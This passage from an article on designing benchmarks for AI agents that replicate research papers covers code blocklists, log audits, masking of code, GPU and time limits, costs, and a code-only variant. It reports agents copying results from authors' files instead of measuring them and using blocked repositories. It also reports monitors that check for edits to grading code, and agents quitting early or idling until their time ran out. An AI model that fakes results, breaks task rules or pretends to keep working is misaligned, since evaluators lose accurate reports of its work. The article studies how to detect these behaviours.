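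Authors could resolve only some of these cases from their own records. Salunkhe and colleagues considered having people reproduce all the papers for comparison, but decided against it because it would take too much work and it would be difficult to confirm the intended procedure with every paper's authors.

A cheaper approach would be to investigate only the misses. Four agents attempted each paper, so a builder can first compare their results. If several faithful attempts arrive at the same wrong number, the most likely cause is an error in the target or the paper, though agents can also share a mistake. The builder could then run the official code a few times on the same hardware, which is possible for the 61 misses in the Run and Retrain tiers. Three runs would cost about $72, based on RECLAIM's average estimate of about 12 H100-hours for a Retrain paper and its price of $2 an hour. If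 a result still didn't match, the builder could send the authors a short question about it, which would be much less work for them than helping to write a full rubric.

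## Blocking access to the official code

Task builders can run the official code to find out why a faithful attempt missed its target. If the agent can also use the code, the task becomes rerunning it, and the score mainly measures how well the agent can run and repair someone else's program.

Starace and colleagues ban the official code because they wanted PaperBench to measure whether agents can write and run complex experiments from scratch, and CORE-Bench already tested how well agents use existing research code.

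### What agents do when they have the code

RECLAIM's results suggest that agents with access to working code rarely rebuild anything. In 58 of the 73 successful runs, the agent ran the authors' main script. Another 13 successes were on papers with no released code, so nearly every success on a paper with code seems to have come from running that code.

This still takes skill, because the agent has to install the right software, repair what is broken and choose the right files. In 18 of the 136 runs on papers with everything released, Salunkhe and colleagues identified the main fault as measuring the wrong released artifact. This mistake is easy to make with a repository like TabDPT's, which had been updated to a newer model than the one in the paper.

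A repository can also contain the answer. In nine RECLAIM runs, the agent reported a number from the authors' files instead of measuring it. This never happened on papers without code.

Whether to allow the code depends on what the builder wants to learn. Hugging Face and alphaXiv let agents use official repositories in their ICML 2026 challenge because they mainly wanted to check papers' claims and encourage reproducible research, rather than test the agents. Even for checking claims, though, an independent implementation may expose a bug that would usually also affect a rerun of the official code.

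### PaperBench's blocklist

PaperBench lets agents browse the web, but Starace and colleagues give each paper a blacklist that covers the authors' code repository and any other online replications. The agent can still read documentation, download libraries and datasets, and look up the work the paper cites. This is close to how a researcher would work if their only restriction were having to write the code independently.

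The blocklist should also cover other people's replications, because copying one would save about as much work as copying the official code. Someone has to search for them, and new ones can appear at any time. PaperBench is more than a year and a half old, so anyone running it today should search again before relying on the original blocklists.

OpenAI enforced the rule after each attempt. A simple program searched the agent's logs for the blocked terms and saved each match with a few surrounding lines. A person then reviewed the matches, and if the agent had used a blocked resource, the attempt scored zero.

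This happened in 10 of 646 attempts, or about 1.5%. If those ten would otherwise have averaged 20%, the zeros lowered the average over all attempts by only 0.3 percentage points. The effect on a single agent could be larger. Each agent in the main experiment made 60 attempts, so if all ten zeros belonged to one agent and replaced average scores, they would cut its overall score by a sixth.

Scoring a detected breach as zero is simple and leaves the agent nothing to gain from it. But a low score can then mean that the agent can't do the work or that it broke the rules. Builders can separate the two by also reporting how many of each agent's attempts received a zero for a breach.

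The people who attempted PaperBench tasks for comparison had the same rule. They could work however they liked, including with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, as long as they didn't consult any site on the blocklist. Without this rule, PaperBench would have compared people adapting the official code with agents writing their own.

### What a search of the logs can establish

A match shows only that a blocked term appears in the log. Many papers include the address of their code, so it may end up in the log when an agent reads the paper. A search engine may also list the repository among results that the agent never opens. Someone therefore has to read the surrounding text before an attempt loses its score.

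Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search covers only the terms on the list and only what the log recorded. OpenAI found ten breaches, but the true number may be higher. The builders could estimate how many the search missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged logs in full. If 100 of them contained no breach, the builders could be about 95% confident that the rate among unflagged attempts was below 3%. That would still allow for up to 19 missed breaches in the other 636 attempts.

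The rate of 1.5% may also be out of date. It comes from models from early 2025, most of which often stopped well before their time ran out. Newer agents that work longer and look up more material have more chances to come across a blocked page, though they may also be better at following the rule.

A blocklist can't stop a model from using code that it memorized in training, and a log search can't detect this, because the log covers only the attempt. The human participants could also have received memorized code from an AI assistant.

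Builders could look for memorized code by comparing each submission with the official repository. An unusual detail in both, such as the same bug, would be hard to explain by chance. Ordinary similarity would be much weaker evidence, because correct implementations of the same equation often look alike.

Garikaparthi and colleagues built a broader check for ResearchGym. After each run, a language model agent reads the logs, the history of saved versions and the file changes, and flags problems such as unauthorised edits to the grading code or results that look too perfect. During development, the team tested the agent by planting known kinds of cheating, and revised its instructions in response. The agent can recognise suspicious behaviour that a list of blocked addresses would miss, but the planted examples test only the kinds of cheating that the team thought of. The agent can also be wrong,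 so a person should still confirm what it flags.

### Filtering the web in advance

ResearchGym also tried to prevent breaches. It kept web search but limited it to material from before an October 2024 cutoff, and it blocked 160 addresses related to its five papers, or about 32 per paper. These include GitHub pages, conference proceedings, project pages, and arXiv and its mirrors. ResearchGym needs a longer list than PaperBench because its agents have to invent a method, so it must block the paper as well as the code.

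Each filter can block pages that the other misses. Two of the papers went online in late October 2024, so a filter based only on the month might have let them through. The address list blocks pages that the builders know about, while the date filter also removes unlisted later discussions of the papers.

Filtering by date makes sense when an agent has to invent a method, because the original authors couldn't read later work either. It is less realistic for replication, because someone replicating a 2024 paper today would use current documentation, including advice on errors people discovered after the paper came out.

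A stricter approach is to remove general web search but let the agent download approved libraries, datasets and model weights. This leaves the builders far fewer pages to worry about. But the agent can't look up an unfamiliar error message, or read earlier work that the paper it is replicating relies on, unless the builders provide it. PaperBench's papers would be harder to replicate under this rule, because authors often refer readers to earlier work for details of the method.

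### Deleting the key code and removing the internet

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cuts off internet access completely. The benchmark, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science, including machine learning, databases and robotics. For all but one task, the researchers took a paper's official code, deleted the part that implements the paper's contribution and left everything that part depends on unchanged. The other task is an original codebreaking challenge, and some tasks share a source paper, so the benchmark draws on slightly fewer than 48 papers.

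One task is based on SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster. Most of a video model's running time goes to attention, the step that relates different parts of a video. SVG-EAR computes part of the attention exactly and estimates the rest. The builders deleted the functions that choose which parts to compute exactly and the functions that do the calculations. The rest of the program still calls these functions by name, so the agent has to write replacements, and it may edit only the files that contained the originals.

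The agent works in an isolated environment. Its only outside connection is to a program that relays its requests to the language model and the changes it submits. The deleted code is in a separate environment with the grading program and the final tests. During its five hours, the agent can submit any number of versions and gets a score on the development tests for each. It then chooses one version for the final tests, which include cases it has never seen.

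With this design, nobody has to keep a list of addresses up to date or decide whether a match in a log was a breach. But the agent can't look anything up, and the builders have to supply every library, dataset and model in advance. This is manageable when the agent starts from a working repository, because the builders know what it needs. It would be much harder for PaperBench, where each agent may write a different program that uses different libraries.

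FrontierCS 2 requires the agent to do better than the authors, so it doesn't test replication. To pass, the agent's version must meet a threshold on every measure in every final test. Mang and colleagues set these thresholds from the performance of the deleted code. For SVG-EAR, the new version can take at most 96% of the original's time, and its image quality must stay within narrow limits.

Thresholds like this give some protection against memorization, which an offline environment can't. Some of the source papers date from 2023, so recent models may well have seen their code in training. But if an agent reproduced the original SVG-EAR code exactly from memory, that code would take about as long to run as the original, so the agent would fail. Remembering the code could still help, because the agent could start from a good solution and spend its time improving it.

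The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of the tasks, and there were 16 tasks that none of the 12 agents passed. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that the leaderboard had grown to 20 models by December 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 still first. The builders also have more than 100 private tasks, which Faisal describes as a guard against models training on the public ones.

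These pass rates are weak evidence of whether agents can implement a method from its description, because an agent can pass with a different method. One task concerns a system that lets people look up a database entry without revealing which one they want. In the authors' version, every reply includes many extra values, but the user needs only one of them. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced these values with two checksums, short summaries from which the user can work out the one they need. According to Faisal, this reduced the data per lookup by 27%. This is impressive engineering, but in a replication task it would count as a departure from the paper.

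### Masking functions in a working repository

Task designers can also delete code while still asking the agent to reproduce the published method. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this in their AutoExperiment benchmark, described in *From Reproduction to Replication*. In the working repositories of four papers, they identified 85 functions that the experiments depend on, averaging 26 lines each. Each task removes one to five of these functions. The agent gets the rest of the code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with all its numerical results removed.

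The agent writes the missing functions, runs the experiment and reports the results. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces when run. Kim and colleagues use this output instead of the numbers in the paper, so an error in the paper can't make a task impossible. The agent has tools for editing files and running commands but none for searching the web.

Builders can move a task gradually from rerunning a paper's code towards rebuilding it by removing more functions. Models from early 2025 did much worse when two functions were missing than when one was. The last column of this table shows the pass rate expected for two functions if an agent had the same, independent chance of getting each function right.

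| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Expected for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

Much of the drop is therefore expected, because the agent has to get two functions right instead of one. The actual rates are somewhat lower than the calculation predicts, which may mean that missing functions are harder to write when the code around them is also incomplete. With five functions missing, most models almost never passed, and the same calculation predicts a pass rate of 0.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's models are much stronger, so these pass rates are out of date. But by the same arithmetic, even an agent that gets each function right 90% of the time would complete only 59% of the tasks with five missing.

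Agents can also infer a lot from the remaining code. When Kim and colleagues removed one function, agents often did fairly well without seeing the paper, presumably because the function's name and the code that calls it showed what it had to do. Access to the paper mattered more when more functions were missing. A task with one missing function therefore mostly tests whether an agent can read code, and builders who want to test whether it understands the paper need to remove more functions.

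Leftover code can also steer an agent towards a particular approach. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 ResearchGym runs on teaching a model new tasks without it forgetting old ones, and found that the agents all followed the same basic recipe under different names. The researchers think the competing methods in the supplied code often influenced the agents' choice of method. In a replication task, this influence would make the work easier, because the surrounding code already reflects many of the authors' decisions.

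Masking is less realistic than withholding all the code, since researchers seldom receive a repository with a few functions missing. The agent also doesn't have to install the software or work out which experiment to run. Masking requires repositories that work well. Kim and colleagues chose papers that other researchers had already replicated, and whose code was well documented and closely matched the text. Many published papers would not meet those conditions.

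### Papers whose authors released no code

If a paper's authors never released their code, the builder only has to block other people's implementations. Such papers also provide the most realistic test of rebuilding, because the agent is in the same position as any researcher who wants to replicate them.

RECLAIM includes such papers alongside others with more complete releases. For each tier, the table shows the number of papers reproduced by the best agent and by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents overall.

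| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent in the tier | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights (Run) | 34 | 14 (41%) | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, no weights (Retrain) | 33 | 9 (27%) | 9 (27%) |
| Data, no code (Reimplement) | 33 | 5 (15%) | 4 (12%) |

The best agent in the last row was Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by one paper. Picking the best of four agents in each tier also slightly overstates how well any single agent does, so it's safer to follow the same agent across the tiers.

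If the tiers were equally hard, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 41% to 12% would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Its drop from 41% to 27% is much weaker evidence, because a difference that large would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The other three agents had similar success rates in the Run and Retrain tiers, and three of the four agents had a higher average score in Retrain than in Run. So missing weights may not make much difference.

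Missing code seems to matter more. All four agents had their lowest success rate on papers without code. Together they succeeded in 10% of runs on these papers (13 of 132), compared with 22% of runs on the others (60 of 268).

The mistakes in these runs suggest why code helps. In 38 of the 132 runs without code, the agent's main mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 24, it was running the wrong experiment. Working code settles many of the choices that lead to these mistakes. Ten runs without code never started an experiment, compared with one in the Run tier. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked part of it against a figure in the paper before spending much GPU time.

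Even so, the gap between the tiers doesn't measure the effect of code alone, because each tier contains different papers. The papers without code need more compute on average, and they may cover different topics or describe their methods in less detail. Any of these differences could lower the success rate even if the code were available.

Builders could measure the effect better by testing the same papers with and without access to the code and weights, which would keep the topics, writing and target experiments the same. They could give an agent the 34 Run papers again, with the same target and GPU allowance for each, but block the code and weights. At RECLAIM's average cost of $12.21 per run, one extra attempt at each paper would cost about $415, though rebuilding would probably cost more than average. The agent might still remember some of the blocked code, which would make the measured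 effect too small. With only 34 papers and one attempt per condition, the builders could detect a large effect but not a small one.

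## Setting GPU, time and money limits

An agent that can't use the official code has to write and debug its own, then run it on a GPU, so the builder must decide how much time and computing to allow. Agents will fail at work they could have done if the limits are too tight, but a single attempt can become expensive if they are very loose.

### Four separate limits

A builder may need to limit the agent's working time, its GPU, its spending on online services, and the length of the later reproduction run. In OpenAI's PaperBench runs, each agent had one A10 GPU, $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, and up to 12 hours to work. The reproduction run could take up to another 12 hours.

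OpenAI chose these limits for its own runs, and Starace and colleagues say they settled on 12 hours for practical reasons. PaperBench's rules don't restrict the agent's running time or computing, so another team could give its agent a week and eight GPUs and still report a valid score. The rules only encourage researchers to report what they used.

Under RECLAIM's conversion factors, 12 hours on an A10 equals about 1.6 hours on an H100, so an agent given 12 hours on an H100 would have nearly eight times as much compute.

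PaperBench also tells developers to supply keys for any online services the agent needs, because it doesn't test whether an agent can open an account. Builders who provide credit should record what the agent spends it on, because the agent could use the credit to run the paper's experiments or to have a stronger model write the code.

The 12-hour limit on the reproduction run made no difference in 2025. The average script took 5.5 minutes, and none reached the limit, even though the agents' instructions gave a limit of seven days.

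A script can finish quickly because it crashes or leaves out most of the experiments, and the agents of 2025 earned very little of the credit for execution. These short run times therefore don't show that the papers were quick to replicate.

Newer agents write scripts that run for much longer. *AgentTime* allowed each reproduction run four hours on an H100, equivalent to about 31 hours on an A10. Six of the 19 graded runs reached that limit. They came from only three papers, but they suggest the cap OpenAI used in 2025 could now cut off a good share of submissions. When a run reaches the limit, the judge grades whatever output exists by then, so an agent does better if its script runs the most important experiments first and saves each result immediately.

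### What counts as time

In PaperBench, the time an agent's programs take to run counts towards its 12-hour limit. An agent that spends ten hours training a model has only two hours for everything else, unless it keeps working while the training runs.

OpenAI excluded from the time limit any time agents spent retrying failed requests, which were usually caused by server errors or rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer can send). Under a 12-hour limit, an agent that spent three hours on retries could keep working until 15 hours after it started. This seems fair, because such delays depend on the server and the customer's account, not on the agent's ability. But a training job already under way would presumably keep running during the retries and gain GPU time that didn't count toward the limit. Builders can make this visible by also reporting the total elapsed time.

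Excluding retries doesn't help an agent whose model responds slowly. In one *AgentTime* test, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 25 seconds per step when the evaluators reached it through an outside service. At that speed, an agent could take about 1,700 steps in 12 hours, and a service twice as fast would allow about 3,500. Results under a time limit therefore depend partly on how fast the provider's servers are.

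RECLAIM avoids most of this problem by metering GPU time. The agent requests GPUs on a shared cluster and decides how many to use and for how long. Its allowance shrinks while it holds them, even if they are idle. An agent with a slow model loses no allowance if it releases the GPUs while it waits for the model's output.

A builder can also limit spending. *PaperRepro* (2026), a system for checking the results of social science papers, stops its agents once a task has cost more than $4 in model fees. A spending limit doesn't depend on a model's speed, but it lets expensive models do less work. A 12-hour PaperBench attempt with o1 cost about $400, so at that rate $4 would have paid for about seven minutes. A fixed sum also buys more work when prices fall, which makes scores from different years harder to compare.

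### What happened when agents couldn't stop early

OpenAI instructed agents to use all their time unless they had reproduced all of the paper's core contributions. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still frequently stopped early, with a message that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues found that a common justification for stopping early was that the task called for only a partial reproduction.

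The team therefore tried a second setup, IterativeAgent. It had no tool for ending the attempt, and the model was prompted to take only the next step each time. The table combines the scores from the original setup with the IterativeAgent scores from The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test*.

| Model | Could stop early, 12 hours | Could not stop early, 12 hours | Could not stop early, 36 hours |
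|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | Not tested |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | Not tested |

The 12-hour limit wasn't the main obstacle for o1 and o3-mini in the original setup, because their scores rose a lot without a longer limit. But Claude's score fell. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed its ability to stop early without changing the prompts. Because they made both changes at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from working longer.

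Tripling o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours raised its score by only 1.6 points. Its code development score fell slightly, from 43.3% to 42.4%, while its execution score rose from 4.5% to 7.4% and its result match score from 0% to 1.4%. These small gains are what we would expect if the extra time mainly helped o1 to get existing code running.

The team also graded snapshots of o1's work on four papers after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. The scores mostly levelled off after the first hour. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't work out how to improve it. If the model fees were spread evenly over a 12-hour attempt, about $367 of the $400 paid for the last 11 hours.

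### Comparing agents with people over time

The people who attempted PaperBench tasks improved much more slowly than o1 at first, perhaps because they were still reading the paper. They overtook o1 only after 24 hours of work. After 48 hours, their best attempts averaged 41.4% on three papers, compared with 26.6% for o1. The result of this comparison therefore depends on the time limit, since o1 would have scored higher with a limit of 12 hours.

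The comparison also favours the people. The human score uses the best of three attempts, while o1's score is an average over three runs. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about, and after the first week only the person with the best attempt on each paper continued. Participants worked part-time over up to four weeks and recorded their hours on timesheets, so they could think about a problem between sessions without that time being counted.

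The 48 hours include time when nobody was working, because the clock kept running when a participant left an experiment going overnight. Four of the human attempts had a faster GPU, the A100, because there weren't enough A10s. Starace and colleagues expected this to make little difference to the scores, since the reproduction run still used an A10.

These details make the 24-hour crossover imprecise, but they don't explain why o1 stopped improving so early. A 12-hour limit would have taken away a large part of the people's final score but very little of o1's.

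The comparison is also out of date, because newer agents seem to achieve more in less time. The three agents from 2026 in *AgentTime* averaged between 32% and 40% on three PaperBench papers, although the evaluators asked them to work for only 5 minutes to 3.3 hours. These averages aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's results.

### Asking an agent to work longer

The main experiment in *AgentTime* tested whether agents use extra time well. It covered 222 tasks, from exam questions to training models. Each agent attempted each task three separate times, with a different requested duration each time. The longest requested duration was typically 16 times the shortest.

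Scores were the same with the longest request as with the shortest for nearly two-thirds of the tasks, and rose for only about a quarter. GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer on the long requests and improved on 23% of the tasks.

Some agents also filled the time without making progress. The evaluators read the records of 49 runs in which Astra worked on a practical task and finished on time. In 11, it was still working productively near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. A builder who requires agents to use all their time should therefore check what they do with it.

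This is weak evidence about replication, because many of the tasks were short questions on which more time could hardly help, while replicating a whole paper nearly always leaves something more to do. When the evaluators asked Claude Fable 5.1 to work 16 times as long, it worked only about twice as long across all tasks, but about eight times as long on the five benchmarks with open-ended work, including PaperBench.

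### RECLAIM's GPU allowances

In RECLAIM, the agent's GPU allowance for each paper is the upper limit of the paper's computing band.

| Allowance per paper (H100-hours) | Papers | Total for one agent (H100-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59 | 472 |
| 32 | 29 | 928 |
| 96 | 12 | 1,152 |
| All | 100 | 2,552 |

The estimates for the 100 experiments add up to about 1,154 H100-hours, so an agent gets a little over twice the estimated total. Some of this margin is necessary. In two of the successful attempts described earlier, on TAMI and LayerNorm Scaling, the agent used about four and six times the estimate. If the builders had set each limit at twice the estimate, both would have run out of GPU time.

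On average, each agent used 472 of its 2,552 hours, or 18.5%. The average for failed attempts is higher, at 29%, because it weights every attempt equally, while the 18.5% depends heavily on the 12 papers with the largest allowances. These papers account for 45% of the available hours, and agents used 6.2% of that time.

Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that compute isn't what limits reproduction in RECLAIM. They are probably right that bigger allowances would have made little difference, since the agent left 94% of its GPU time unused.

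For the 12 largest papers, 6.2% of the allowance is about 6 H100-hours per attempt, but the builders estimated that each experiment needed more than 32. Unless most of these estimates were far too high, agents usually stopped before they could have run the full experiment, so their low use doesn't show that the experiments needed little computing.

Many attempts ended before GPU time became a problem. In 68 of the 400 runs across all bands, the agent's main failure was that it couldn't install the software, never started an experiment or crashed before producing any numbers. In other runs, the agent ran the wrong experiment, which more GPU time wouldn't have fixed.

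Agents also differed in how much of their computing allowance they used. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest, used 26.2%, and MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest, used 10.4%. Stronger agents may use more computing because they more often get as far as a full experiment, but with only four agents, the pattern could be a coincidence.

### NatureBench's uniform four hours

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a four-hour limit for each of its 90 tasks. The tasks come from papers in six Nature-family journals, such as *Nature Methods*, and mostly concern scientific uses of machine learning. The agent gets a paper's data and a description of the problem, but not the paper's method, and tries to match or beat the published result using its own method.

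Three tasks use no GPU, 70 use one RTX 3090 or 4090, and the 17 most demanding use one A800. The agent can check how much time is left and submit solutions for scoring as it works. The clock stops while the scoring program runs.

The builders analysed 900 attempts by ten agents, of which about 610 failed to match the published result or had no valid score. They attribute 24.4% of these failures (about 149 attempts, or one in six of the total) to insufficient budget or time. The most common cause, at 45.1%, was choosing the wrong method.

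Salunkhe and colleagues contrast this result with their own and note that they set RECLAIM's limits to suit each experiment. A uniform limit is easier to explain and run, but it gives the same four hours to a task that needs 20 minutes of training and one that needs a day. Matching the GPU to the task only partly corrects for this.

The different goals probably matter as well. An agent looking for a better method can always try another idea, so it is more likely to run out of time than one repeating a specified experiment. The cause of a failure can also be a matter of judgement. If an agent spends three hours on a poor method and has one hour left for a good one, someone could blame either the time limit or the choice of method.

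*NatureBench* also checked its tasks with a test closer to replication, in which two agents were given the original papers and told to reproduce the methods. On the final 90 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result or beat it on 30, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21. *NatureBench* attributes the remaining failures to the uniform limits and the agents' abilities, not to faults in the tasks. The four-hour limit therefore seems to have stopped some faithful replications too, although rerunning those tasks with more time would give stronger evidence.

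### What a full benchmark costs

Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour PaperBench attempt with o1 costs $400 in model fees and $66 to grade. At those prices, one attempt at each of the 20 papers costs:

20 × ($400 + $66) = $9,320

Three attempts at each of the 20 papers cost $27,960 in total, at 2025 prices for one model and excluding the GPU. The GPU adds little, because the 60 attempts use at most 720 A10-hours of working time, or $720 at an assumed price of $1 an hour.

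Credit for online services could add much more. If each of the 60 attempts used its own $1,000 credit in full, the total cost would rise by $60,000. Few papers need close to that much, so a builder could set a lower default and raise it for those that need more.

Repeating attempts is worth some extra cost because results vary widely. On a paper about adapting image models with masks, o1 scored 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8% in three attempts with the original setup. A team that ran it only once could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well it handles that paper. Averaging over 20 papers removes much of this noise, but Starace and colleagues still recommend several attempts per paper.

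RECLAIM is much cheaper, at $12.21 per attempt on average. The four agents cost $4,835 in total, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. The GPU accounted for 78% of the total, while in PaperBench model fees were by far the largest cost. This is mainly because RECLAIM tested cheaper models. Its average also excludes grading, so the two averages don't cover the same costs.

ResearchGym's costs are more evenly divided. Garikaparthi and colleagues estimate that a full run can cost over $300 in model fees and about $360 for an A100.

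With metered GPU time, a high limit costs nothing unless agents use it. At $2 an hour, an agent that used its whole RECLAIM allowance would have run up a GPU bill of $5,104, but the average was $944. A builder has to be able to afford the maximum but can usually expect to pay much less. As agents become more persistent, the actual cost may move closer to the maximum.

A team with a fixed sum to spend can also choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested this with two models on 29 machine learning engineering tasks. Individual attempts improved with longer time limits. But when the researchers took the best of several attempts within a total of six hours, the results stopped improving once each attempt could last three hours. Agents told to use up to 12 hours used far less on average.

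In PaperBench, the agent can't see the rubric, so it can't reliably choose the best of its own attempts. If the evaluators choose the best attempt after grading, the score measures what the agent can achieve with several tries and outside help in selecting one. Several short attempts are still useful for estimating an average score, as long as each is long enough to run the experiments.

### How to tell whether a limit is binding

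Builders can begin by counting how many attempts end at the limit and how many end because the agent stops. If nearly all attempts reach the limit, it is probably too tight. But a limit can also constrain an agent that never reaches it. An agent with eight GPU-hours may skip a ten-hour training job, run a much smaller one and finish with six hours left. Someone has to read the logs to find such decisions.

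Agents may also make these decisions badly. In *AgentTime*, three leading agents predicted how long they would take on each task. Their predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were overestimates. An agent that overestimates how long an experiment will take might skip one that it had time to run. The predictions covered whole tasks of many kinds, so this is still a guess about how agents plan GPU time.

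The meaning of unused time also depends on whether the attempt succeeded. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports 12 attempts to replicate four papers without the authors' code. The agents had access to a cluster of machines with eight H100s each, but for two of the papers they used only local computers. For one of these two, three attempts matched all their targets in a median estimated time of 2.2 hours, so the available computing was ample for that paper.

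An agent that fails with time left may have wrongly thought it had succeeded, given up, or met a problem that more time couldn't solve. RECLAIM's agents gave a readable verdict on their own work in 359 runs and claimed success in only 128. In most of the other 231 runs, the agent seems to have stopped without believing it had succeeded.

Some of these decisions may have been sensible, for example if the agent had run the right experiment and got the wrong number. But many agents could have used the remaining GPU time to check part of their method against the paper or to repeat an experiment with a different random seed. Agents also stop early on other kinds of tasks. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a benchmark where agents rebuild existing programs, in which 97.4% of runs ended before the agent had used half its token budget.

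RECLAIM's results suggest that its limits were ample for most papers and that its agents often failed early or gave up too soon. The evidence is weakest for the 12 largest papers. Too few agents used much GPU time on them to show whether 96 hours would be enough for an agent that did everything right.

Builders can test both explanations on a sample of papers by rerunning some attempts with twice the limit, and others with the original limit but without the option to stop early. If only the longer limit raises scores, the original was too tight. If scores rise when agents have to continue, they were giving up too soon. At RECLAIM's average cost, running both tests on 20 papers with three attempts each would cost about $1,500, and probably more because the agents would work longer. Where official code exists, running it within the limit would also help, since a limit too short for that code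 is also too short for an agent that has to write its own first.

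## Code-only variants that skip execution

Some evaluators save money by grading an agent's code without running it. OpenAI released PaperBench Code-Dev, a variant that works this way, alongside the full PaperBench benchmark. Starace and colleagues expected it to give a preliminary, noisy indication of how an agent would do on the full benchmark. Researchers have since used it to score several systems that turn papers into code.

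### What Code-Dev removes

The agent works on the same 20 papers as in PaperBench and still has to write code for their experiments, but nobody runs its reproduce.sh script on a fresh machine afterwards. The judge ignores the execution and result match requirements and grades only the code development requirements, checking whether the source code appears to implement each one correctly. The agent doesn't need a GPU because no experiment has to finish. It can still test its code on a CPU, but it gets no credit for doing so.

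Starace and colleagues say that, in practice, nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it. They acknowledge that reading the code could be enough in theory, because a fully correct implementation would run and give the paper's results.

Code-Dev keeps 3,674 of PaperBench's 8,316 requirements, or 44%. The share varies enormously between papers.

| Subject of the paper | All requirements | Code development | Share kept |
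|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks that solve differential equations | 1,963 | 126 | 6% |
| Masks for adapting image models | 331 | 87 | 26% |
| Choosing small training sets | 916 | 485 | 53% |
| Generative models | 69 | 58 | 84% |
| Predicting which examples a language model will forget | 921 | 872 | 95% |
| All 20 papers | 8,316 | 3,674 | 44% |

The paper on differential equations pulls the total down, because it has 1,815 of the benchmark's 4,076 execution requirements. The median paper keeps 53%.

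These counts don't show how much of the score is left, because requirements have different weights. Suppose a rubric branch has requirements for code development (weight 1), execution (weight 1) and result match (weight 2). An agent that satisfies only the code development requirement gets 25% for that branch in PaperBench and 100% in Code-Dev.

OpenAI's full runs allow a rough estimate of the overall weights. When o1 could not stop early, it scored 43.3% on code development, 4.5% on execution, 0% on result match and 24.4% overall. If the weights were the same for every paper, these scores would imply that code development had 51% to 56% of the weight. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 57% to 59%. An agent that wrote perfect code but never got any of it to run could therefore score more than 50% on the full benchmark.

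### How much it saves

With o3-mini as the judge, Code-Dev reduces the cost of grading an attempt from about $66 to $10. Starace and colleagues also expect attempts to take half as long, since the agent doesn't have to run the experiments. This would reduce o1's model fees from $400 to $200 per paper, so one attempt at each paper would cost:

20 × ($200 + $10) = $4,200

The full benchmark costs $9,320. The code-only variant saves $5,120 of that, including $4,000 from shorter attempts, though the $4,000 is expected rather than measured. Evaluators could also shorten attempts at the full benchmark, since o1's scores there mostly levelled off after the first hour.

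These totals leave out the GPU, which would add little. A small team may benefit more from not having to set up GPU machines for the attempts and again for the reproduction runs.

### How well it predicts the full score

Starace and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.48 between o1's Code-Dev scores and its full scores. Code-Dev scores therefore account for only about 23% of the variation in full scores (0.48 squared). If each data point is one of the 20 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.76.

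They also fitted a line to the scores:

PaperBench score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

o1 averaged 43.4% on Code-Dev, for which the line gives 0.45 × 0.434 + 0.05 = 0.245, or 24.5%. Its actual PaperBench score was 24.4%. This looks like an excellent prediction, but a line fitted in the standard way always passes through the average of its own data. If Starace and colleagues used these same runs, the two numbers would have matched even with a correlation of zero.

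The line is much less useful for a single paper. o1's average scores on individual papers ranged from 9.8% to 46.6%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Guessing 24.4% for every paper, without the Code-Dev scores, would typically be off by about 11 points. With a correlation of 0.48, using the line reduces that error only to about 10 points.

Differences in rubric weights may explain much of this. Suppose an agent earns 40% of the code development credit on each of two papers and no other credit. If code development has 90% of the weight in one rubric and 20% in the other, the full scores are 36% and 8%, although both Code-Dev scores are 40%. A low correlation between Code-Dev and full scores across papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is giving credit to bad code.

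Code-Dev looks much better for comparing agents. OpenAI published Code-Dev results only for o1, but the code development scores from OpenAI's full runs are a reasonable substitute, because o1 scored almost the same either way (43.3% and 43.4%). The table applies the line to these scores.

| Model and setup | Code development score | Line's estimate of full score | Actual full score |
|---|---|---|---|
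| o1, could not stop early | 43.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could stop early | 35.4% | 20.9% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could not stop early | 27.5% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| o1, could stop early | 19.5% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| o3-mini, could not stop early | 16.4% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, could stop early | 9.8% | 9.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, could stop early | 7.7% | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| o3-mini, could stop early | 5.1% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
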